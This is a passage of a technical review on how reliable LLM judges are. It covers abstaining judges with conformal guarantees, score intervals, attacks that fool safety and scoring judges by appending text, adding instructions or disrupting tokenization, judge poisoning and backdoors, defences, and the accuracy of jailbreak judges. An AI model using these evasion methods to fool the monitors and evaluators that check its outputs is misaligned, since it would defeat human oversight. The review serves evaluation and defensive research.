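Every joint error rate is below 10%, as guaranteed. But on MSC, the panel of three models declined almost two thirds of the cases and was wrong on more than one in five of the rest. A user cannot fix the error rate on those remaining cases by multiplying the target by the coverage once, because the stricter target lowers the coverage again.

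On MSC, MC³ raised the three-model panel's coverage from 36.4% to 46.2%, which is still below the 49.5% that a single model achieved with three different prompts. A mixed panel may therefore not be worth using when one available judge is clearly the strongest.

The proof has a gap similar to SCOPE's, though probably less serious. It treats the thresholds from the first step as fixed, but the user computes them from the same calibration cases that determine t. Using separate cases for the first step would solve this.

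The sample is also smaller than the 600 pairs in each dataset suggest, because they come from only 100 dialogue contexts, each with four replies compared in six pairs. Cheng and colleagues rightly keep each conversation on one side of the split, which leaves about 50 contexts for calibration. The allowance for one unseen case should therefore be 1/51, or about 2 percentage points, instead of the 0.3 points that 300 independent pairs would require. The rule then guarantees a joint error rate of at most about 11.5%, not 10%.

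### Scores with a margin of error

A judge that gives scores rather than choosing a winner can return a range, such as "between 2.2 and 4.6 out of 5", instead of abstaining. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to build such ranges for ratings of summaries and written reasoning.

In the simplest version, the user records how far the judge's score is from the human score in each calibration case. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the 90th smallest distance becomes the margin of error. If that distance is 1.2, a score of 3.4 becomes the interval from 2.2 to 4.6. The methods tested use the judge's probabilities for all five ratings to give clear cases narrower intervals. If humans only give whole-number ratings, the user can trim an interval such as 2.2 to 3.9 to the single rating 3 without losing coverage.

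The interval is guaranteed to contain the human score in at least 90% of cases, averaged over calibration sets and over all cases. The literature calls this coverage too, but it is unrelated to the share of accepted verdicts. Like the other guarantees, this one does not hold separately for each kind of answer, so the intervals could miss most of the very low scores.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a standard method called conformalized quantile regression, the average interval was 1.15 points wide for the factual consistency of summaries, 2.87 for coherence, and 3.82 for reasoning on the DROP dataset. The scale runs from 1 to 5, a width of 4 points, so the average DROP interval covers nearly all of it and gives almost no information about the score. Any interval wider than 2 points contains the middle score of 3, so it cannot show whether an answer is above or below the middle.

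Other methods gave narrower intervals but often fell short of the guaranteed coverage. One method's intervals averaged 1.86 in width on DROP and contained the human score only 68.9% of the time. Chance can't explain such a shortfall over 30 random splits. The reasoning datasets have only about 200 cases each, and some methods may have used the same few cases to fit a model and to set the interval.

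Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a developer wants to release only answers that humans would score above 3.5. An interval from 3.8 to 4.9 supports releasing the answer, and one from 1.2 to 3.1 supports withholding it, but one from 2.2 to 4.6 supports neither. The developer can use the intervals to abstain by making a decision only when the whole interval lies on one side of 3.5. A decision can then be wrong only when the interval does not contain the human score, which happens in at most 10% of all cases on average. This again bounds the joint error rate, not the share of decisions that are wrong.

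## Know Thy Judge and RobustJudge: measuring judges by attacking them

The guarantees described so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead the judge. To find out how easily a judge can be misled, researchers attack it on cases where they already know the correct verdict.

### How an attack test works

An attack test starts with outputs that have reference labels. The researcher records the judge's verdicts, alters each output in a way that should leave the correct label unchanged, and runs the judge again. If a(x) is the altered version of output x, y its label and f the judge, the share of correct verdicts that the alteration turns into mistakes is

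$$\text{flip rate} = P\big(f(a(x)) \ne y \mid f(x) = y\big).$$

Many studies report only a judge's error rates before and after an alteration, which can hide some of the errors the alteration causes. If the alteration makes the judge newly wrong on 15 outputs out of 100 and newly right on 10 others, the error rate rises by only 5 points.

The calculation assumes that y stays the same. Suppose a language model rewrites a harmful answer as a story and leaves out the details that made it dangerous. "Safe" is now the correct verdict, but the test would count it as a mistake. Someone therefore has to label the altered outputs again, preferably without seeing the old labels. Relabeling matters most when the alteration rewrites the output, because an alteration that only adds text leaves the original content in place.

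### Four safety judges on the same 100 outputs

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four open-weight models that label outputs safe or harmful: HarmBench's classifier, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Developers use such judges to score safety tests and to filter the outputs of live systems. The test used 100 outputs from JailbreakBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models. Three human annotators had labelled each output by majority vote, half of them harmful and half safe.

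The first set of alterations changed only the style. Another language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote every output as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. The attacks in the second set added text to the output: an instruction addressed to the judge, a long harmless passage at the end, or harmless passages at both ends. These attacks require no access to the judge.

Each cell gives the share of harmful outputs that the judge called safe, then the share of safe outputs that it called harmful.

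| Alteration | HarmBench | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% / 22% | 50% / 10% | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% |
| Bulleted list | 14% / 16% | 48% / 10% | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% |
| News | 24% / 20% | 52% / 8% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 10% |
| Story | 36% / 14% | 70% / 4% | 2% / 18% | 12% / 6% |
| Instruction to the judge | 12% / 14% | 50% / 8% | 6% / 12% | 2% / 12% |
| Harmless text at the end | 24% / 8% | 28% / 8% | 8% / 6% | 100% / 0% |
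| Harmless text at both ends | 12% / 16% | 90% / 2% | 28% / 4% | 100% / 0% |

The story style had the largest effect of the three. HarmBench's classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful outputs, up from 6, a rise of 24 percentage points, and ShieldGemma missed 35, up from 25. WildGuard missed 6, up from 1, but this is weaker evidence because five changed verdicts would all go the same way about 6% of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. Llama Guard 3 became slightly more cautious.

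Changed labels can't explain these results. People who relabeled the outputs without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with the original labels on all of the lists and stories and 99% of the news versions. For the labels to account for HarmBench's decline, 12 of the 50 harmful outputs would have had to become harmless when retold as stories.

The attacks reversed the ranking of the judges. WildGuard was the most accurate on the unaltered outputs, but it classified every harmful output as safe when harmless text was added at the end or at both ends. Adding text at the end had the opposite effect on ShieldGemma, which then missed 14 harmful outputs instead of 25. An attack that works on one judge can therefore fail against another, or even help it catch more harmful outputs.

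Eiras and colleagues describe HarmBench's classifier as the most robust under attack, but its robustness depends on how much text is added. When a much longer passage was appended, the classifier missed 94% of the harmful outputs. Testing a judge at only one moderate setting can therefore make it look safer than it is.

The researchers did not have people relabel the attacked outputs. They argue that the labels still apply because the harmful content remains. This argument is convincing for attacks that only add text.

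Eiras and colleagues also attacked Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters. The added instruction raised the share of harmful outputs it called safe from 6% to 90%, and they conclude that general-purpose judges may be even more vulnerable. But the judge also called 90% of the safe outputs harmful, which it would not have done if the instruction had persuaded it to call everything safe. The instruction may have confused the judge about which answer meant "harmful", or the researchers may have recorded its answers the wrong way round. The other two attacks, with miss rates of 34% and 42%, are clearer evidence that the judge is vulnerable.

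In practice, a model trained to evade safety tests could add the text, or a user could get an ordinary model to include it. Eiras and colleagues added the text themselves, so they measured the judge's weakness but not how hard it is to get a model to produce such outputs. Users can get a model to alter its output in at least one other class of attack. A review by Al Masoud and colleagues describes an attack in which the user gets the model to disrupt how its output is split into tokens, the units of text a judge processes. This reduced the detection of unsafe content by 12% on average across ten judges. For one of them, ShieldLM, detection fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

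### How RobustJudge counts a success

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests judges that score an answer or choose the better of two. The first version, from June 2025, uses an automated framework called RobustJudge to run 15 attack methods and 7 defences on 12 judge models. A later revision covers 8 defences and 13 models and uses larger samples. The figures below come from the first version unless stated otherwise.

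The cases cover translation, summarization, code, logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Each has a reference answer and a weaker one. The attacker can change only the weaker answer, not the judge's instructions, and cannot see the reference answer.

The attacks differ in the access they need. Eight add or substitute fixed text and need no feedback from the judge. The other seven search for text that works. Three of these use the judge's responses, and one uses its output probabilities. The remaining three run the search on a model the attacker controls, then transfer the result to the judge.

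When the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, RobustJudge compares the change in score with the change in the answer's quality:

$$\text{corrected gain} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{10} - (q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}).$$

Here s is the judge's score and q is an automatic measure of quality between 0 and 1, based on similarity to the reference answer. An attack that rewrites the answer may also improve it, in which case some of the higher score is deserved. The correction accounts for this without human relabelling. The attack succeeds if the corrected gain is above zero.

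This definition can count an attack as successful even when it doesn't raise the judge's score. If the score stays at 2 while the measured quality falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the corrected gain is 0.05 and the attack counts as a success. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the average score fell slightly under attack, but the reported success rate was 57%.

The published corrections also do not fit the formula, because the quality of an altered answer should depend on the attack, not on which judge reads it. For translations judged by OpenChat-3.5, the correction is about 0.26 for all 15 attacks, including one that replaces the answer with an empty one, which cannot have improved its quality. For those judged by Qwen2.5-7B, it is about 0.08 for all but one attack. The scoring results are therefore only a rough guide.

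When the judge compares two answers, an attack succeeds if the judge fails to choose the reference answer. RobustJudge tests the answers in both orders and averages the results. This measure comes closer to counting wrong decisions, but it doesn't subtract the mistakes the judge makes without an attack.

The table shows the success rates for translation. The combined attack puts several kinds of fixed text into one answer.

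| Judge | Combined attack: scoring | Combined attack: comparing | Average of 15 attacks: scoring | Average of 15 attacks: comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 100% | 28% | 60% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 60% | 72% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 63% | 71% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 72% | 65% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 3% | 61% | 4% |

Li and colleagues say attacks on comparisons succeed less often because the judge has a good answer to compare with. This probably helps, but part of the gap comes from how success is defined. A scoring attack succeeds if it moves the score from 2 to 3, while a comparison attack has to make a bad answer beat a good one. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the revision that a higher score does not necessarily change a decision.

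Simple attacks often did better than search-based ones. This may be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, because the researchers limited the number of search steps to save computation.

RobustJudge also concludes that judges of knowledge and reasoning are more robust than judges of text, but its results support this only in part. Across four judges, the combined attack had an average success rate of 89% on both summarization and logic, and 65% on factual knowledge. The comparison is also uneven, because RobustJudge has no quality correction for knowledge and reasoning tasks.

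The researchers also tried RobustJudge on a commercial judging platform. Individual attacks had little effect, but a combination raised the scores. The researchers told the operator before publishing.

### The effect of the judge's instructions

A prompt template contains the fixed instructions a judge receives with every case. It may set out criteria, ask for an explanation or tell the judge to write its own answer first. Li and colleagues compared three common templates with one they optimized for robustness. The table gives the average success rate of three attacks on translation.

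| Template | OpenChat-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 11.0% | 12.0% | 40.3% | 13.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 2.1% | 15.4% | 61.7% | 1.1% |
| Google Vertex | 3.1% | 9.8% | 44.3% | 42.8% |
| Optimized | 6.1% | 3.6% | 17.5% | 1.1% |

Al Masoud and colleagues say that the template alone can shift the attack success rate by up to 40 percentage points. This fits Llama-3.1-8B, whose average rate ranges from 1.1% to 42.8% depending on the template. The difference can be larger for a single attack. One never succeeded against this judge with the Arena-Hard template but succeeded in 73% of cases with the Google Vertex template.

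No existing template was best for every judge. The Arena-Hard template worked well for OpenChat-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B but was the worst choice for Mistral-7B, so a developer has to test the template and the model together.

The researchers built the optimized template by starting from Arena-Hard and changing one component at a time, keeping the version that best resisted one attack. They used OpenChat-3.5 as the judge and tested on Chinese-to-English translations. The resulting template transferred well to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but on OpenChat-3.5 itself it did worse than the Arena-Hard and Google Vertex templates. The comparison is reversed in the paper's text because the averages for those two templates are given there as 20.08% and 23.06%, whereas the individual results in the paper's table average 2.08% and 3.06%.

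Changing the template can also change a judge's confidence, so an abstaining judge needs a new threshold afterwards.

### Defences and their costs

RobustJudge tests preventive defences, which change what the judge reads, and detectors, which try to block attacked answers before they reach the judge. The table compares four preventive defences when OpenChat-3.5 scores translations. The first row comes from the earlier test without a defence.

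| Defence | How it works | Average attack success | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60% | 100% |
| Re-tokenization | Randomly splits the text into different tokens | 17% | 100% |
| Delimiters | Mark where the answer begins and ends | 61% | 97% |
| Warning | Tells the judge to ignore attempts to change its task | 61% | 100% |
| Reminder | Restates the task before and after the answer | 63% | 100% |

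Only re-tokenization lowered the average attack success rate. It stopped most attacks almost completely, but the combined attack still succeeded every time. An attacker who can choose the method will use the one that works, so the highest success rate matters more than the average. Re-tokenization also worsens verdicts on ordinary answers, a loss described in the revision as substantial.

The detectors can be compared by how many attacked and clean answers they flag. The tests used equal numbers of attacked and clean answers, so the share of clean answers flagged can be calculated from the published accuracy.

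| Detector | Attacked answers flagged | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 53% | 57% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 62% | 60% |
| Language model as detector | 65% | 33% |

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable, and the windowed version checks it section by section. Neither could tell attacked answers from clean ones in this test. Perplexity can work better against other attacks. Al Masoud and colleagues cite a study of short phrases that raise a judge's score, in which perplexity detection had an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.82. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

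The language-model detector was the best of the three, and the revision describes it as a better compromise than re-tokenization. It needs one extra model call per answer. But it caught only 13% of the answers produced by an attack that rewrites the whole text, and its false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 answers were attacked, it would flag six or seven of them along with about 330 clean ones. For an abstaining judge, each flag works like an abstention, so coverage would fall by a third even without any attacks.

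Another defence is to use several judges. In a study by Maloyan and Namiot that Al Masoud and colleagues summarize, attackers evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, while committees of seven different models reduced attack success to between 10% and 19%. This requires seven judges per case, and it works only if most of them resist the attack. If a majority decides and an attack fools each judge independently with probability 60%, it fools the committee 71% of the time, more often than it would fool a single judge.

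Developers can also train a judge on attacked examples. Al Masoud and colleagues describe reward models trained this way, which accepted almost none of a class of content-free answers. Reward models score answers during another model's training. This is a strong result for a known attack, but automated search can find new inputs of the same class, so a judge trained on one set of inputs still needs testing on others.

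### Evidence from newer judges

Al Masoud and colleagues divide attacks on judges into those made during training and those made while the judge is in use. RobustJudge belongs to the second group. Know Thy Judge would too, but it is not among the 45 studies they selected.

Neither study's tests would reliably detect attacks from the first group. In one experiment, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score the judge gave to the attacker's model. A poisoned judge can behave normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger. Another attack makes small changes to the written criteria. It reduced accuracy in judging harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while the judge still performed well on the benchmark used to check it.

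Stronger models are not always safer judges. In Maloyan and Namiot's study, attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time against open-weight models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But content-free answers fooled newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4, at rates reaching 80% or more. Larger models were more vulnerable to these answers, apparently because they tend to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the answer they were given.

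RobustJudge gives no clear ranking either. Its first version found that JudgeLM-13B, a model trained specifically for judging, had the lowest average attack success rate, but that rate was still 69%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The last two differed more in corrected gain, which averaged 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for DeepSeek-R1, or about 1.2 and 5.6 points on the ten-point scale. The revision finds no model family that is robust throughout and no consistent advantage for reasoning models.

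An attacker may not need access to the judge they want to fool. Al Masoud and colleagues report that attacks developed on the open-weight Llama-3-8B succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4 and 88% against Claude 3 Sonnet. The newest judges in their table of attacks date from 2025, so these results do not show how the strongest judges of 2026 would perform.

### Would an abstaining judge have declined?

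Neither Know Thy Judge nor RobustJudge reports how confident the judges were in their verdicts on altered outputs. The published figures therefore don't show how many of WildGuard's 50 mistakes under the strongest attacks had confidence below the threshold at which an abstaining judge would send the case to a human. It could be all of them, in which case no harmful output would get through, or none.

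The results do limit the joint error rate. WildGuard was wrong on 50 of the 100 attacked outputs, so a version that used the same verdicts but sometimes abstained would have a joint error rate of at most 50%. Its accepted error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which verdicts passed the threshold. All four safety judges in Know Thy Judge are open-weight, so the researchers could have read the probabilities behind each verdict without running the judges again.

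RobustJudge comes closer to answering the question because it tests each comparison in both orders. If a judge rules only when it prefers the same answer both times, an attack has to work in both orders, but RobustJudge publishes only the average across them. Llama-3.1-8B failed in 43 of 60 comparisons under the combined attack, so it could have failed in both orders on anywhere from 13 to 21 of the 30 pairs. OpenChat-3.5 failed in 17 comparisons, which could mean 0 to 8 pairs.

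Checking both orders would probably not stop an attacker who prepared for it. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack designed to work wherever the altered answer appears, with average success rates between 89% and 99%. SCOPE's confidence score also relies on swapping the order, so it could miss such an attack too.

To settle the question, a study would have to publish the label, verdict and confidence for each case before and after the attack, and in both answer orders if the judge compares answers. Anyone could then apply their own confidence threshold and count the remaining mistakes.

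## A Coin Flip for Safety: judges that score jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually rate a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attacked model (the victim) gives a harmful answer. A judge classifies each answer as harmful or not. Jailbreaks target the victim, whereas the attacks in Know Thy Judge and RobustJudge target the judge. But a jailbreak can still cause the judge to misclassify answers, because it changes how the victim writes.

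Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four judges with human labels on the outputs of jailbroken models and concluded that the judges did little better than a coin flip. This describes the results fairly, but the sample was much harder to judge than the full set of outputs a judge sees in a safety test.

### Which outputs people labelled

Schwinn and colleagues took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and put them to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

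- Direct prompting sends the unaltered request, several times if necessary.
- GCG runs an automated search for added text that makes the victim comply.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search.
- PAIR has a second language model reword the request.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts and keeps the output that a judge finds most harmful.

People labelled 6,642 outputs on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired annotators for the rest. They rechecked 90 of the hired annotators' labels and agreed on whether the output was harmful in 95% of cases. An answer that attempted to help could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice.

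To save labour, A Coin Flip for Safety had people label only the outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. They agreed that 1,437 of these, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, but its counts and score distribution both fit 22%.) Nearly four in five of the successful attacks StrongREJECT would have reported were therefore false, even though the people labelling them counted partial compliance as harmful.

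The preselection removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, 900 of them plain refusals, and a judge gets every refusal right but guesses on the other 100. It is right 95% of the time, even though it guesses on the outputs that decide the attack success rate. This may partly explain why earlier validation studies found high agreement with humans. The preselection also removed any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had missed, so the study can detect inflated success rates but not understated ones.

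### Accuracy under three kinds of shift

For the main comparison, the researchers drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs from each combination of attack and victim, 2,746 in all. On this balanced sample, random guessing is 50% accurate. In the full set, a judge that called every output harmless would have been 78% accurate.

The four judges were Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, all built for safety labelling. The paper reports their average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. Accuracy varied with the attack, the victim model and the kind of request, and it differed widely between individual requests. Outputs from smaller victim models were slightly harder to judge.

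These shifts also interact. On direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma-27B's. A developer therefore can't measure the classifier's accuracy once per attack and apply it to every victim model. Each combination of attack and model has only about 137 outputs on average, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so an accuracy of 45% is compatible with guessing.

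A different cut-off would not have helped. The researchers tested this with AUROC, which here measures how well a judge's harm score ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones, not right verdicts above wrong ones. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG, where 0.5 is chance. The other judges also often did little better than chance, though Qwen-3-32B's outputs were easier to judge.

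Abstention cannot make a judge reliable if its AUROC is near 0.5 and it uses the same harm score as its measure of confidence. On the balanced sample, about half of the accepted verdicts would be wrong however strict the threshold. With a threshold calibrated on ordinary outputs, the judge could accept many of these wrong verdicts.

### When the judges agree

Combining the judges did not solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues averaged the judges' scores and found no clear correlation with the human ratings. They also measured agreement with a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call an output harmful, the score is

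$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 when they all agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. A system that accepts unanimous verdicts and escalates the rest would accept those mistakes.

The researchers also tested whether the judges share errors by measuring a fourth judge's accuracy on outputs that the other three got wrong. Accuracy was 17% for one judge and 30% for another. If the errors were unrelated, each judge would be about as accurate on these outputs as on any others. The pattern could arise if the judges tend to flag the same harmless answers. Even if their errors were independent, combining such weak judges would help little, since a majority vote of three judges that are each 57% accurate is right only 60%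 of the time.

Schwinn and colleagues turned these findings into two datasets. JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs on which at most one judge was right, and is meant for testing new judges. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests that the judges handled best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%, so they still get three in ten verdicts wrong on a balanced sample. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the judges' accuracy on the same labels. Filtering also narrows what a safety test covers, and a model could be most dangerous on the requests that are hardest to judge.

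### Four judges, four success rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 outputs that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each output, and the majority label was the reference. Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose chat models given short judging instructions.

The paper reports precision (the share of flagged outputs that are harmful), recall (the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags) and accuracy. The other figures in this table can be calculated from those three.

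| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmless outputs flagged | Success rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16.0% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 12.6% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3% |

Human labellers marked 45% of the outputs as harmful. The classifier overstates this figure and the chat models understate it, with the smallest chat model doing so by a factor of 15. If a new defence appeared to cut an attack's success rate to 3%, a reader would need to know whether the judge was more like the one in the first row of the table or the one in the last.

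*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer-facing agents, concludes more generally that a near-zero rate from a judge with low recall is uninformative about the true rate. This is slightly too strong if the recall is known. If a judge catches 20% of harmful outputs and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 3% implies a true rate of 15%. But few researchers know their judge's recall on the outputs of a new attack.

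Gao tested only one dedicated classifier, on data chosen to validate it, so the results don't show that dedicated classifiers in general flag too much. The chat models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may miss far less. Newer safety judges also disagree with each other. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, compared Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by about 30% for two of the victim models.

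Gao also tested how easily harmless framing changes a judge's verdict. A refusal sentence placed before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts but only 0.4% of the classifier's, although an automated search with access to the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30. A jailbroken model could mislead a judge without anyone intending it, by opening with a refusal and then complying. In a human check of 80 altered outputs, all still harmful, the refusal misled an annotator twice.

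### Correcting a reported rate

If a judge's error rates are known, one can estimate the true success rate. Let α be the true share of harmful outputs. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, which is the same as recall, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected attack success rate as

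$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Solving for α gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge better than random guessing, with a TPR above its FPR.

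On Gao's data, the formula gives 45% for all four judges, as it must when the error rates come from the same outputs. On new outputs, a smaller denominator magnifies errors in the observed rate. The denominator is 0.81 for HarmBench's classifier, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the estimate by 1.2 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, the denominator is 0.053, and the same error shifts the estimate by 19 points.

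Gao, like Schwinn and colleagues, uses a simpler correction that multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. This gives 44% for HarmBench's classifier, which is close to the true rate, but only 8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The product is the share of outputs that are both harmful and flagged, so it leaves out the harmful outputs the judge missed. Gao acknowledges that the method does not correct for low recall.

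Precision also depends on how common harmful outputs are. A judge with a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.10 has a precision of 87% when half the outputs are harmful, but only 25% when 5% are. A precision measured on one attack can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

Schwinn and colleagues measured precision on outputs from the attacks themselves, which avoids this problem. Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks on Gemma-3-1B, but the lowest after the correction.

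### Error rates from the wrong outputs

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the test outputs differ from the calibration set, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is truly harmful. The correction therefore remains valid if the share of harmful outputs changes, but not if an attack makes harmful or harmless outputs harder to recognize.

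A shift in a judge's error rates can greatly change the attack success rate inferred from its verdicts. As an invented example, suppose a judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.65 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.10 on ordinary outputs. An observed success rate of 0.40 then implies a true rate of (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.65 − 0.10), or about 55%. If the attack changes the victim model's writing so that the TPR falls to 0.40 and the FPR rises to 0.25, the same observed rate implies a true rate of (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.40 − 0.25), or 100%.

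The correction can also give a positive success rate to an attack that never succeeded. Such an attack would have an observed rate of 25% under the second set of error rates. A researcher who corrected that rate with the first set would report a true rate of 27%.

The HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate differed between two tests. It flagged 16% of the harmless outputs in Gao's test, while *JailbreakBench* (2024) found a rate of 26.8% on a set that included harmless examples chosen to resemble harmful ones.

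Comparisons between victim models have the same problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's true and false positive rates are 0.90 and 0.30 for one model and 0.76 and 0.16 for the other, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The second model looks safer, although the two are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a jailbreak study whose judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

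*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which the correction, applied with the same error rates for both models, ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In a test on exam questions, the difference between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. The smaller this difference, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch in error rates between models.

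On a balanced sample, this difference equals twice the accuracy minus one. A Coin Flip for Safety reports an average accuracy of 57%, which gives a denominator of 0.14, so each percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes about seven points in the estimate. If accuracy is below 50%, the denominator is negative, and a higher observed rate would imply a lower true rate.

Measuring the error rates on outputs from the same attack and victim would remedy this, but once people have labelled a random sample of those outputs, the judge may no longer be needed. If people label 200 of them and about half are harmful, the share of harmful labels alone estimates the success rate to within about 7 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the judge with a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.10 gives a margin of about 10 points, even with unlimited further verdicts from the judge.

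Fiedler describes a method called PPI++ that makes better use of the labels. It starts from the human average and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on the labelled outputs differ from those on the rest:

$$\hat\alpha = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here ȳ is the share of outputs that people labeled harmful, and p̂ is the share that the judge labeled harmful. The weight λ (unrelated to the threshold in earlier sections) depends on how informative the judge is. If λ is zero, the method ignores the judge. The method needs new labels for each victim, which limits the savings but avoids relying on error rates measured elsewhere.

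### Many tries, one success

Attack success rates often count a request as a success if the judge flags at least one of several outputs. More outputs give the victim model more chances to produce a harmful answer and the judge more chances to make a mistake.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one answer per request, none of their three evaluation methods found a success. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% according to a check for missing refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to Qwen3-30B with detailed scoring instructions. In an informal review, one of the researchers found harmful answers to about 42% of the requests. Repetition therefore seems to have exposed both a real weakness in Llama 2-7B and errors by the judges.

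Suppose all K outputs for a request are harmless and the judge flags each one independently with probability f. The chance of at least one false success is

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

| False-positive rate (f) | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

A false-positive rate of 5% is realistic. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) chose GPT-4 as its judge after a check on 100 outputs, in which GPT-4 misjudged 3 of the 62 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 4.8%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 13.5%. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one false success would be about 40% at the lower rate and over 99% at the higher. A validation set that seems large enough for single verdicts can be far too small for repeated attempts.

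The judge's mistakes on one request are rarely independent. If it always misjudges the answers to 5% of requests and never misjudges the others, the false success rate stays at 5% however many tries there are. Real judges probably fall between this case and full independence, unless the attack uses a judge's feedback to look for outputs that score well, as GCG-REINFORCE does in its search. Schwinn and colleagues found that the attacks' outputs did not become consistently more harmful as the search went on, although they labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged.

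Asking the judge again removes only some of these errors. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a success only if several independent calls to the judge all return "harmful". If false alarms are random and occur in 5% of calls, requiring three "harmful" verdicts reduces the rate to about 0.01%. Repeated calls don't help if the judge misreads the same output every time. The rule also misses some real successes. A judge that recognizes a harmful output in 90% of independent calls would do so three times in a row in only 73% of cases.

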